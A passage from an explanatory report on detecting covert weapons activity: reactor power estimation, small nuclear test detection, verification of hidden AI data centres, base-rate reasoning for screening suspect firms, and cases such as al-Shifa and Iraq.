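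Slides from the Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation R&D, the part of the department that funds such work, show the fan speed varying substantially while the reactor stayed at full power. The fans adjust to the air's temperature and humidity to return the water at a constant temperature. A model that treated a slower fan as a sign of lower reactor power would therefore report a change that had not happened. The researchers used a physical model of the cooling tower to predict the weather's effect and correct for it.

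Sensors also fail, which leaves gaps in the data. In *Predicting The Power Level Of A Nuclear Reactor*, Parikh, Flynn and colleagues (2020) predicted a reactor's power from vibration, sound, radiation, electrical signals and ventilation. Naive Bayes, a simple method that can easily ignore missing measurements, did better than a random forest.

The sensors in these experiments were "outside" only in that they were independent of the reactor's own instruments. Clamping a sensor to a power line or pointing a camera at a coolant pipe requires the owner's permission or covert access. The method could help inspectors check a known reactor, but it would not find a hidden one.

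### Small nuclear tests

An underground nuclear explosion sends vibrations through the rock, as do earthquakes and mine blasts. Seismologists can often tell explosions from earthquakes because an explosion pushes the rock outwards in all directions, while an earthquake makes two sides of a fault slide past each other. An explosion therefore produces stronger pressure waves (P waves), relative to its sideways waves (S waves), than an earthquake does, so a high ratio of P to S suggests an explosion.

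Mine blasts are harder to rule out because they are explosions too. Miners usually set off many charges a fraction of a second apart, which leaves a distinctive pattern, and they blast at known mines during working hours. A neural network can learn these differences from labelled recordings. But monitors cannot distinguish a single large chemical explosion from a nuclear explosion of the same size by vibrations alone. They need other evidence, such as radioactive gas.

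The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not yet entered into force, bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network includes seismic stations, stations that listen for sound in the air and oceans, and stations that sample the air for radioactive material. According to *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the network can detect nuclear explosions above the equivalent of 100 tons of TNT anywhere in the world, and smaller ones in some regions. This threshold is for detecting an event, which is easier than proving what caused it.

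The problem grows quickly below that size. One common formula for explosions in hard rock gives the seismic magnitude as

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

where *Y* is the explosion's energy, or yield, in thousands of tons of TNT. For 100 tons the magnitude is 3.7, and for one ton it is 2.2. Each step down of one magnitude brings about ten times as many earthquakes, so somebody looking for one-ton explosions has about 30 times as many earthquakes to rule out, and weaker signals from each. There are also far more mine blasts of that size. If a region had 10,000 small events a year and a classifier labelled 99% of them correctly, it would still mislabel 100.

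Human experts have made such mistakes too. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists located the event under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site, and most concluded it was an earthquake. A state can also muffle a test by detonating the weapon in a large underground cavity, which may weaken the vibrations by a factor of up to about 70. An explosion of 1,000 tons could then look like one of about 14 tons.

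No distant seismic station can detect the smallest nuclear tests. In these experiments, scientists use ordinary explosives to squeeze plutonium inside a steel vessel underground. The usual interpretation of the nuclear test ban treaty allows this if the plutonium does not sustain a chain reaction. Both the lawful and the prohibited versions set off the ordinary explosive, so the vibrations would be nearly the same. The United States accused Russia, and possibly China, of prohibited tests of this kind in 2019, and gave more details of its accusation against China in February 2026.

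De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues propose that inspectors measure gamma rays from the debris in the vessel. More fission leaves more radioactive products relative to the remaining plutonium, so the ratio between their gamma rays indicates the yield. The ratio also depends on things inspectors may not know, including the thickness of the vessel, the amount of plutonium and the time since the test.

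The researchers therefore simulated 66 million combinations of yield and other conditions, and trained a model on 82 ratios from each. The model correctly classified tests as above or below a threshold of 1 kg of TNT more than 95% of the time, even when the yield was only 100 grams from the threshold. Its estimates of the yield had an average error of 12.4%. These figures apply to measurements taken between a month and a year after the test.

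The results come entirely from simulations, in which the debris coats the vessel's wall evenly and the detector stands 20 centimetres away. In a real vessel, the debris may be spread less evenly. The method also estimates the yield, but whether a test breaks the treaty, as usually interpreted, depends on whether it produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. The researchers suggest that states could agree on a yield limit instead. Inspectors would also have to know where the vessel was and be allowed to stand next to it.

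### Hidden data centres

No treaty yet limits how much computing power a country may use for AI, but some researchers have studied how states could verify compliance with one, and whether an undeclared data centre could be used to evade it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several signs that a foreign government could look for without permission, including heat, cooling equipment, power use and chip purchases.

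Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. If each AI chip needs 1.5 kW, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips need 150 MW, nearly twice the output of the Oak Ridge reactor. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because this heat is hard to hide, and they suggest that machine learning could classify the images. But lawful data centres, factories and power stations also give off heat, so a hot building is at most a reason to look further.

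Wasil and colleagues also describe how an owner might hide the heat, by putting the data centre underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. That could work well. If a river carries 500 cubic metres a second, 150 MW will warm it by only about 0.07°C once mixed. The water would be warmer at the outlet, but an analyst would need to know where to look.

Power use can also give a rough estimate of a data centre's computing capacity. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, 10 MW would supply about 6,700 chips. If each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, together they would take about 43 days to do 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, roughly what it took to train the largest AI models of 2024. If the chips are twice as efficient as the analyst assumes, the same work would take about three weeks. Wasil and colleagues concede that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.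 An observer also has to get the electricity data, possibly by espionage, and an owner who builds next to a power station may be able to keep the consumption off the public grid.

Chips are another possible trace, because few factories can make the most advanced ones. An investigator could compare a country's chip imports with the number of chips in its declared data centres, as the UN inspectors compared Iraq's growth medium with its hospitals' needs. If imports surge far beyond those needs, a company may be stockpiling chips for a new building or reselling them abroad, so Wasil and colleagues go too far when they write that such a surge "would indicate non-compliance". The accounts would also need to be very accurate. In a country with a million declared chips, an error of 5% would be 50,000 chips, enough for a hidden site of 75 MW. A state could also avoid new imports by making its own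 chips or using old ones.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that outside monitoring can plausibly detect large-scale AI infrastructure but is limited against a determined effort to hide it, especially if the owner spreads the chips over several smaller sites. They do not estimate how likely any of the methods is to find a hidden site.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put less weight on such monitoring. They consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and one of their goals is to verify that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. They propose six main layers of verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. They treat satellite images and open-source information as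 "less robust" supplements.

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in a system like this. However, they expect that people could get around the technical layers until much more research is done, and they say it is unclear how well the three human layers would work. The technical layers also depend on reaching the chips. A power meter in a declared data centre cannot detect chips that never went there, so the search for hidden sites would probably rely heavily on intelligence agencies and on people who disclose what they know.

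### Why large, fixed sites are easier to find

The four cases differ in how much the signal stands out and in how well anybody has measured the method's performance.

| Target | Ordinary background | Best reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark vessels | Ships that need not broadcast | Paolo and colleagues: over 95% of ships longer than 50 m detected | Misses most boats under 15 m |
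| Power of a known reactor | Weather and routine changes in cooling | Rao and colleagues: 3.47% error | Sensors close to one reactor, with known power levels for training |
| Nuclear tests | Earthquakes and mine blasts | De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues: worldwide detection above 100 tons | Smaller tests need inspectors on site |
| Hidden data centres | Lawful data centres and heavy industry | No measured detection probability in Wasil and colleagues | Small, buried or scattered sites |

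Large sites are easier to detect because they produce a stronger signal and there are fewer of them to check. A laboratory where 60 people work might use 300 kilowatts of power, and the Oak Ridge reactor gives off nearly 300 times as much heat. If a country has 500 sites that use more than 50 megawatts, analysts can investigate every one. The same country may have 100,000 buildings that use around 300 kilowatts, including schools, offices and supermarkets, which is too many to investigate.

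Observers can also image a fixed site repeatedly, while a dark vessel may appear in only one image. To map oil platforms and wind turbines, Paolo and colleagues combined all the radar images of each place over six months, which removed moving ships and left fixed structures. With one image every six days, that is about 30 images. If the noise is random, averaging them reduces it by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, which makes much fainter objects visible.

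These methods do not help much with a small biological laboratory. Its freezers, ventilation and incubators produce the same heat and noise whether the staff are making a vaccine or a weapon, and averaging a year of images would only show an ordinary building more precisely. Mobile phone data might show people coming and going, but the pattern would probably be much the same as at any other laboratory. Several weak signs together may be stronger evidence than one, provided that they do not all have the same innocent cause.

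Even a large site can be easy to see and hard to identify, as Al Hakam was for the UN inspectors in Iraq.

### Why a model may fail at a new site

A model trained at one site learns patterns specific to that site along with those that follow from physics. At Oak Ridge, one of the four pumps became less active as the reactor's power rose, because the others had taken over. A model could learn to treat a slowdown in this pump as a sign of higher power, which would be wrong at a reactor with a different arrangement. A reactor that uses river water instead of cooling towers would have no fan noise to detect, so the model might classify it as off while it was running.

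A model may rely on features specific to one site, and this may be hard to notice. Tibbetts, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of Nuclear Reactor Operations Using Spatial Importance and Multisensor Networks*, placed 12 sets of sensors around the Oak Ridge complex and studied which measurements their models relied on. At one location near the reactor and cooling tower, variation in the magnetic field had an importance of 0.64, on a scale where all the measurements add up to 1, compared with 0.005 for average temperature. The magnetic signal probably came from nearby electric motors or power cables. It was useful at that spot, but another plant may have different motors in different places, and moving the sensor could matter as much as changing the reactor.

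Other detectors can also fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. Rocks differ in how they carry P and S waves, so a seismic model trained in one region may give wrong results in another. An AI data centre cooled by rooftop fans will look different in infrared from one cooled by cold seawater. Researchers trained the ship classifier on vessels that broadcast their identity, then applied it to vessels that do not. The gamma-ray model has so far been trained only on simulated tests.

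Researchers can find out how serious the problem is by testing a model at a location that wasn't used to train it. Paolo and colleagues partly did this by dividing the ocean into squares and keeping the test squares well away from the training squares. The ship classifier worked in new stretches of water, although it still had to be tested on ships with AIS. For reactors, researchers would train a model at one plant and test it at another. Chichester, Cárdenas and colleagues (2021), in *ATR*, describe plans and support for collecting MINOS data at a second site, the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. Without such a test, the 3.47% error has been shown only for Oak Ridge.

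Building known physics into the model also helps. The relation between heat, water flow and temperature is the same at every water-cooled reactor, although the constant *B* and the arrangement of pumps vary. Engineers can then adjust the model to a new plant using a short period at known power levels, which takes much less data than retraining it from scratch.

That kind of adjustment requires the operator's help, such as running a declared reactor at 10%, 50% and 100% power while inspectors record the results. Inspectors won't get that help at a secret reactor, so the model has to work there the first time, even though nobody outside the plant knows its layout.

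## Setting the alarm threshold and combining weak signs

Detectors for ships, reactors, papers and purchases give each case a score, and somebody has to decide what score should raise an alarm. The decision is hardest when real cases are very rare, because then even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms.

### A million firms

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 firms, and 20 of them are covert buyers for a secret weapons programme. The *base rate*, the share of firms that are covert buyers, is 0.002%. A detector flags 90% of the covert buyers (its *detection probability*) and 1% of the innocent firms (its *false alarm rate*).

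The detector finds 18 of the 20 covert buyers, but it also flags about 10,000 innocent firms, so only about 1 alarm in 556 (0.18%) is real. Somebody who hears that the detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent firms might mistakenly think that a flagged firm is 99% likely to be guilty.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer and makes it easier to add more evidence later:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

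A covert buyer is 90 times as likely as an innocent firm to raise an alarm (90% against 1%), so the likelihood ratio is 90. Before the alarm, the odds that a given firm is a covert buyer are 20 to 999,980, or about 1 to 50,000. Multiplying by 90 gives odds of about 1 to 555 after the alarm. The CIA's *Theorem for Prediction*, an article for intelligence analysts, writes this rule as R = PL, where R is the revised odds, P the prior odds and L the likelihood ratio. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* applies it to warnings of foreign attack, where analysts must revise the odds as each new piece of evidence arrives.

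For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than 18 innocent firms. Its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0018%, or one innocent firm in about 55,000. Improving the detection probability would barely help. If the detector found all 20 covert buyers but still flagged 1% of innocent firms, only 1 alarm in 501 would be real. Axelsson concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate also limits the performance of software that looks for hackers.

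Some evidence is strong enough to overcome a very low base rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives the example of a standard DNA profile, which has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching an unrelated person. A match is therefore strong evidence even after a search through a million people. The chemical that Iraq could have used only to make VX was evidence of this kind, but most purchases by weapons programmes are much weaker signs.

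### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more covert buyers. An analyst can estimate this trade-off with a model of the scores. *Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003), a study of proposed American systems for finding terrorists, uses two overlapping bell curves, one for innocent people and one for terrorists.

The table applies that model to the million firms. Scores are in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the average for innocent firms. The covert buyers' average score has to be 3.6 to match the detector described above.

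| Threshold | Covert buyers flagged (of 20) | Innocent firms flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 19.5 | 50,000 | 1 in 2,565 |
| 2.33 | 18 | 10,000 | 1 in 556 |
| 3.09 | 14 | 1,000 | 1 in 73 |
| 3.72 | 9 | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 4.27 | 5 | 10 | 1 in 3 |
| 4.47 | 4 | 4 | 1 in 2 |

An analyst can raise the threshold until half the alarms are real, but will then miss 16 of the 20 covert buyers. To find 18 of them while keeping half the alarms real, the analyst would need a better detector or more evidence.

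Engineers draw this trade-off as a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which plots the detection probability against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, whereas improving the detector raises the whole curve. Jensen and colleagues explain that the best point on the curve depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of mistake is. Reasonable people can disagree about that, so choosing the threshold is partly a political decision.

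### Ranked lists and cheap checks

An office that can investigate only 50 firms a month can rank them by score and start at the top, so it doesn't need a fixed threshold. Most data mining methods only rank cases, according to the US National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008), an appendix to a report on counter-terrorism. People then decide where to set the cutoff, presumably based on how many cases they can handle.

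In the bell-curve model, the 50 highest-scoring firms would include seven or eight covert buyers, and the top 600, a year's work, would include about 13. If the office instead picked 600 at random from the 10,000 or so firms that set off the alarm, it would find about one covert buyer.

This may overstate how well ranking works in practice, because the top of the list depends on the far end of the bell curve, where the model is least reliable. Real trade data contain typing errors, newly merged companies and traders with strange but lawful businesses. If one innocent firm in 1,000 were odd enough to outscore every covert buyer, the office would spend its first 20 months investigating innocent firms, though it could use what it learned from them to correct the model.

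A fixed number of investigations also limits the harm, since the office cannot investigate more than 50 innocent firms a month, however bad the detector is. The office then has to ask whether its investigators could find more covert buyers some other way. If one in 20 tips from former employees were right, the office should follow up those tips before investigating alarms picked at random.

A low share of real alarms can be acceptable if checking them is quick and harmless. Suppose an analyst first spends ten minutes on each flagged firm's website and registry entry. Checking every alarm would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year's work for one analyst. (In the NTI and C4ADS trade pilot, analysts got through 46 alarms in about an hour, but their task was easier.) A year's work would be well worth it to find 18 covert buyers, provided that ten minutes is enough to recognise them. If each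 check took a week, one analyst would need about 200 years. And if a bank closed the account of every flagged firm, about 10,000 innocent firms would lose theirs.

Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, testimony to the US Senate, cites a 1971 case in which a court accepted the use of a profile to select air passengers for searches. Only 6% of the people searched were armed. That share would be far too low to justify arresting everyone who fitted the profile, but most people would probably tolerate a short search.

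### Combining independent signs

Suppose the analyst has a second detector that is just as good but uses payments instead of shipments. The analyst can multiply the two signs' likelihood ratios if the signs are independent within each group, meaning that among innocent firms, and likewise among covert buyers, those with one sign are no more likely than the rest to show the other.

Two signs together have a likelihood ratio of 90 × 90 = 8,100, which raises the probability that the firm is a covert buyer to about 14%. A third sign of equal strength raises it to about 94%.

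| Signs the firm must show | Covert buyers flagged (of 20) | Innocent firms flagged | Probability that a flagged firm is covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 10,000 | 0.18% |
| Two | 16.2 | 100 | 14% |
| Three | 14.6 | 1 | 94% |

This is much better than raising the threshold on one detector, because each new sign adds new information. It still misses more than five covert buyers on average, because each of them lacks at least one of the three signs.

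A missing sign is also evidence. Only 10% of covert buyers lack any given sign, compared with 99% of innocent firms, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. If a firm shows two signs but not the third, the probability that it is a covert buyer falls from 14% to about 1.6%. An analyst who keeps looking for signs but records only the ones they find will therefore be much too suspicious.

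The result also depends on the base rate, which nobody knows for a hidden programme. If there were two covert buyers instead of 20, a firm with all three signs would be about 59% likely to be one of them, down from 94%, even though the evidence would be just as strong.

### Signs that share a cause

Two signs that look separate may come from the same source. Suppose two commercial databases show that a firm has imported an unusual amount of equipment, but both copied the figure from the same customs form. If a clerk typed 500 instead of 50 on that form, both databases will be wrong.

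If the second database also flags 99% of the covert buyers and 90% of the innocent firms that the first one flagged, the second warning has a likelihood ratio of only 99 / 90 = 1.1, and the chance that the firm is covert rises from 1 in 556 to about 1 in 506. An analyst who treated the databases as independent would estimate that chance at 14%, about 70 times too high.

Signs can also share a real-world cause. An honest firm that is building a new factory may buy unusual equipment, hire specialists and move large sums of money at the same time. Suppose that 10% of the innocent firms with unusual purchases also have unusual payments, instead of the 1% that independence would imply. An analyst could easily overlook this overlap, but it raises the number of innocent firms with both signs from 100 to 1,000 and lowers the chance that a firm with both signs is covert from 14% to 1.6%.

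The same thing happens when a detector examines the same firms every month. It would flag about 11% of innocent firms at least once in a year if its errors were independent from month to month, but only the same 1% if it repeated its mistakes each time. Jensen and colleagues criticise a 2003 letter to Congress from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, for overlooking this. The letter multiplied one month's false alarms to predict that about 3 million Americans a year would be wrongly identified. That estimate may have been up to ten times too high.

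If a detector keeps flagging the same innocent firms, fewer innocent firms come under suspicion, but a second alarm about a firm is less informative. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every alarm about a possible hacker and ignoring them all. For a trade detector, waiting a month would help if new shipments had arrived by then, but not if the detector scored the same records again.

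Pollanen gives a rough way to estimate how many independent observations a dataset contains. If a person's behaviour on one day tends to resemble their behaviour for about 30 days on either side, a year of daily observations is worth about 365 / (2 × 30), or six, independent ones. He calls this method heuristic, so the exact figure is not reliable, but it shows how a very large dataset may contain little independent evidence.

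Analysts seldom know how much the signs overlap. The National Research Council warns in its appendix that methods for combining different sources either need probabilities that nobody can estimate well or assume, without verification, that the sources are independent. Terrorist attacks and secret weapons programmes are so rare that there are few cases to test the assumptions on.

### Counting many weak signs

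Some systems check a long list of weak signs and flag anyone who shows enough of them. Pollanen considers a system that monitors 1,000 independent signs, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of showing. The chance that an innocent person shows 15 particular signs, chosen in advance, is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But the chance of showing *any* 15 or more of the 1,000 is about 0.0226%, because there are so many ways to pick 15. In a city of a million innocent people, a system with a threshold of 15 signs would flag about 226.

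This result would be quite good for a first screening. Pollanen presents it as a failure, which it would be if the police arrested all 226. If the same rule caught 18 of the 20 covert buyers among the million firms, about 1 alarm in 14 would be real, compared with 1 in 556 for the original detector.

His stronger point is that the system becomes much less reliable as it collects more data. If the number of signs doubled to 2,000 and the threshold stayed at 15, the million innocent people would produce about 83,000 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 23 would bring false alarms back to about 300, but that would work only if the guilty also showed more signs when the system checked for more.

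The method also produces more false alarms for people who appear in a lot of records. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each, with a system that checks 100 signs and flags anyone who shows at least three. In the first, people have a 0.5% chance of showing each sign, and the system flags about 1,400 of them. In the second, closer surveillance has raised the chance to 2%, and the system flags about 32,300. Raising the chance fourfold produces about 23 times as many false alarms. For this reason alone, a company that ships goods every day could easily look more suspicious than one that ships once a year.

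### Jonas and Harper's argument

Many critics have used the base rate problem to argue against searching whole populations. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) argues that data mining is suited to detecting credit card fraud but not terrorism. Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation.

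They argue that major terrorist attacks are too rare and too different from each other to provide a pattern to learn. Banks can build fraud models from many thousands of examples a year, whereas major attacks happen once or twice every few years. The alternative is to look for anything unusual, but nearly everyone is unusual in some way, and a terrorist can try to act normally. They therefore expect nearly all the alarms to be false, and cite a calculation that a system with 99% accuracy would identify about 3 million Americans as potential terrorists.

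Jonas and Harper also compare the consequences of mistakes in marketing and in terrorism investigations. A shop that sends an advertisement to the wrong household may lose a dollar, but a mistaken terrorism investigation takes investigators' time and intrudes on an innocent person's life. They would rather have investigators follow links from known suspects. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials knew that two of the future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda. Both had obtained California driving licences in their own names, and one was listed in the San Diego telephone book.

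The argument about known cases applies even more strongly to secret biological weapons programmes, because only about two dozen are known from history. Besides having many known cases, banks do well because they can check alarms quickly. Suppose one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a bank uses a detector with the same 90% detection probability and 1% false alarm rate as before. Only about 1 alarm in 12 would be real, but the bank can tolerate this because it can text the customer and get an answer within a minute. The answer also gives the bank another labelled example.

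The National Research Council's appendix similarly compares credit scoring with no-fly lists. A lender has years of records showing who repaid and can afford a few bad loans, while an airline security service has almost no confirmed attackers to learn from, and missing even one could be a disaster.

Jonas and Harper's figure of 3 million is correct for a detector that examines everybody once and does nothing else, but it does not apply to a system that ranks people, examines those at the top of the list and looks for further evidence before acting. Earlier in 2006, Jonas had written, in a passage that Taipale quotes, that data mining could be "quite useful" for deciding which of many existing subjects to pursue first.

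Jonas and Harper also misjudge one of their own examples. After the September 11 attacks, the owner of a data company searched its records for people who might have links to terrorism and produced a list of 1,200 names, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper emphasise that more than 99% of the list was wrong, but it was about 66,000 times better than chance. The country had about 300 million people and there were 19 hijackers, so a random list of 1,200 would almost certainly have contained none. Their much stronger objection is that the search took place when everybody already knew who the hijackers were and how they had operated. Its result is therefore little evidence of whether anyone could have found them beforehand.

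A German search after the attacks is better evidence for their view. The National Research Council's appendix describes how the authorities drew up a profile based mostly on the known attackers, including their age, sex, religion and student status. They collected data on about 8.3 million people and ended up with 1,689 possible "sleepers". After a year of investigation, the police had not identified a single sleeper. There may have been none to find, in which case any alarm would have been false, however good the detector. But the police also arrested seven suspected members of a Hamburg cell during this period, and none of them fitted the profile.

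The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". It found little evidence that anyone had properly evaluated the programmes then in use. Harper complained in written answers to the Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), that secrecy made it difficult to tell which programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked. There was therefore little evidence for or against the programmes' effectiveness.

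### Narrower populations and known links

Taipale replied to Jonas and Harper that real systems begin with a group in which actual cases are more common, then apply slower and more intrusive checks to the people who remain after each stage, rather than searching everybody with a single test.

Suppose analysts look only at the 10,000 of the million firms that import certain laboratory equipment, and that these include 16 of the 20 covert buyers. The same detector would find 14 of the 16 and flag about 100 innocent firms, so about 1 alarm in 8 would be real. Jonas and Harper accept this point in principle, because they make an exception for data already known to contain many real cases.

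Narrowing the population works like adding another sign, so the criterion used to narrow it must also be independent of the signs the detector uses. If the detector also relies mainly on equipment imports, its false alarm rate among the 10,000 firms will be high. At a rate of 20%, it would flag about 2,000 innocent firms, and only about 1 alarm in 140 would be real. Either way, it would miss the four covert buyers outside the group.

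Links from known cases can help in the same way, as they did in the search for Pakistani buyers. Suppose that 2,000 innocent firms and ten of the covert buyers share a supplier with a company already known to buy for the programme. If the detector's sign is independent of that link, the detector will flag nine of the ten covert buyers and only 20 of the innocent firms. Nearly a third of the alarms would be real, but analysts would miss the other 11 covert buyers. This approach combines the data mining that Jonas and Harper criticise with the method they recommend.

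Jensen and colleagues tested a way of using links that doesn't need a known case to start from. They simulated 1,000 groups of five people and made 2% of the groups terrorist cells. Each person had links to four others, about half of them in the same group. A first classifier scored each person separately, and a second averaged that score with the scores of everyone linked to the person. The second classifier did better at every threshold.

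A simplified calculation shows why. The terrorists' average score in the first round was 1.5 standard deviations above everybody else's. Averaging a terrorist's score with those of two accomplices and two innocent contacts reduces this gap to 0.9, but it also divides the random variation by √5, so the gap becomes about 2 of the new, smaller standard deviations. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this would raise the detection probability from about 20% to about 38%.

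Jensen and colleagues acknowledge their model's limits. Averaging does little to detect someone who works alone, and members of a cell can avoid contacting each other or add misleading links. The first classifier may also make the same mistake about a whole innocent group. For example, five branches of one honest company might all look strange for the same reason, and averaging their scores would only make the detector more confident in its mistake.

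Taipale also answered the objection about known cases. Attacks are rare, but the acts that lead up to them, such as money transfers, identity theft and the creation of front companies, are common enough for a model to learn. This is true of weapons programmes too, but most people who set up front companies have other aims, such as avoiding tax. If a perfect detector found all 5,000 front companies in the country, and 15 of them belonged to covert buyers, only 1 in 333 of the companies it flagged would be what the analyst was looking for.

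### What better AI changes

Progress in AI has weakened Jonas and Harper's premise that a detector needs thousands of known cases. A language model can work from written instructions, so an analyst can describe what a weapons programme would need and ask which firms' purchases don't fit their stated business. Sharma and colleagues screened biology papers this way, with written criteria and no labelled examples. But with few known cases, it is still hard to measure how often such a model is wrong.

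AI also makes checking an alarm less work, so an office could give all 10,000 alarms a more thorough first check than its human staff would have time for. It could then accept that a much smaller share of the alarms at the first stage would be real. But a frozen payment or a public accusation would harm an innocent firm as much as before.

A better model does not change the base rate either. There are still 20 covert buyers among the million firms, so an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of about 50,000 to have an even chance of being right. A better model can find signs that an older one missed, but only if they are in the data. If a covert buyer and an honest vaccine company have ordered the same fermenter from the same supplier with the same paperwork, no model can tell them apart from those records.

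Using several AI models does not solve this problem. If three models read the same customs form and all flag the firm as suspicious, the same typing error may have misled all three. An analyst who multiplied their likelihood ratios could then wrongly conclude that the firm is 94% likely to be covert. A model that found the firm's lease or electricity bill would add much more evidence than another model reading the same form.

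## Checking an alarm before believing it

Most alarms have innocent causes, so an analyst has to find the cause of each one before anybody acts on it. Suppose a trade detector flags a small veterinary supplier because it has imported a large fermenter and an industrial dryer. The analyst should first check the record against the original shipping document, because the firm that sells the trade data may have attributed another company's shipment to the supplier or counted one delivery twice.

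If the record is right, the analyst lists innocent explanations and works out what else should be true under each. For example, the company might make animal feed or resell equipment.

| Check | Makes feed | Resells equipment | Buys for a covert programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible customers | Farms | Factories and laboratories | Few or none |
| Fermenter still on the premises | Yes | Not for long | Perhaps |
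| Valid business licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The licence doesn't help distinguish the three explanations, because all of them predict it. Whether the company has visible customers is more informative. Suppose 80% of covert buyers have no visible customers, compared with 10% of the innocent firms that set off the alarm. Finding none has a likelihood ratio of 8. If 1 in 556 alarms is real, this finding raises the chance that the company is a covert buyer to about 1 in 70. The company is still very probably innocent, but it is worth a closer look.

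The analyst should also write down in advance what would change the judgement, such as a visitor seeing the fermenter full of feed. Otherwise it is easy to explain away an unwelcome result. Intelligence analysts use a formal version of this procedure, called *analysis of competing hypotheses*, in which they compare the explanations and look mainly for evidence against each one.

Even the first step can go wrong. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents describing a deal for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. State Department analysts soon doubted they were genuine, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for months. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, citing the British government. When the IAEA received the documents, it quickly recognised them as forgeries. One gave the date of a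 meeting as Wednesday 7 July 2000, although that day was a Friday.

### The soil sample from al-Shifa

In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials said the factory made an ingredient of the nerve agent VX, and their main physical evidence was a soil sample.

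According to The Independent, an agent collected the soil and passed it to the United States, and a reputable independent organisation found the chemical EMPTA in it. Rouhi (1999), in the chemistry magazine article *Analytical credibility*, adds that the agent supposedly took the sample two months before the attack and that the analysis took place a month later. Officials released little else about the sample.

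American officials also said that EMPTA had no use except in making VX, that they had seen no commercial products from the factory, and that the Sudanese military patrolled it. The World Socialist Web Site (1998), a partisan outlet, relayed a New York Times report that the agency overseeing the chemical weapons treaty disputed the claim about EMPTA. The following year, the same site reported that Kroll Associates, an investigation firm, had found no evidence of secret activity and no more security than at any chemical plant. Kroll's work was part of the factory owner's case, so it was not neutral either. But the officials refused to let independent analysts check their evidence.

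Even if the laboratory was right about the EMPTA, the factory could have only stored it rather than made it. The chemical could also have come from somewhere nearby, or somebody could have planted it or contaminated the sample. Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that the sample showed only that EMPTA had been present months before the attack, and called for a search of the factory.

A rare chemical is strong evidence only if the test is reliable. Suppose EMPTA never occurs in soil at innocent sites, but one sample in 100 from those sites tests positive because of contamination or a laboratory mistake. The likelihood ratio then cannot exceed 100. A second positive sample, taken by someone else and analysed by another laboratory, could raise the limit to 10,000 if the errors were independent. Clean samples from elsewhere in Khartoum would also have made it less likely that the chemical came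 from another site.

The dispute has never been fully settled. Later court testimony, described in an article in The New York Review of Books, partly corroborated the American claim that al-Qaeda was involved in producing chemical weapons in Khartoum. The testimony makes the suspicion more reasonable but does not show that the work took place at al-Shifa. The factory's owners sued the US government for negligence, and the court dismissed the case on grounds of immunity. According to the International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company et al. v. United States of America*, the court held that the president's judgement had legal protection "whether inaccurate or not".

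### Iraq's hidden enrichment plants

The opposite mistake occurred in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared uranium, including highly enriched reactor fuel, as late as November 1990. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq later admitted it had planned to divert all this fuel after the November inspection and turn it into metal for a bomb. David Kay, who led three of the early postwar inspections, thought Baghdad had cleverly manipulated the prewar ones.

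Iraq was also building undeclared enrichment plants. These used large magnets to bend a beam of uranium atoms, separating the lighter atoms that a bomb needs from the heavier ones. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, eight of the larger separators were in limited operation at Tarmiya by the time of the war, and Iraq was preparing to add 17 more.

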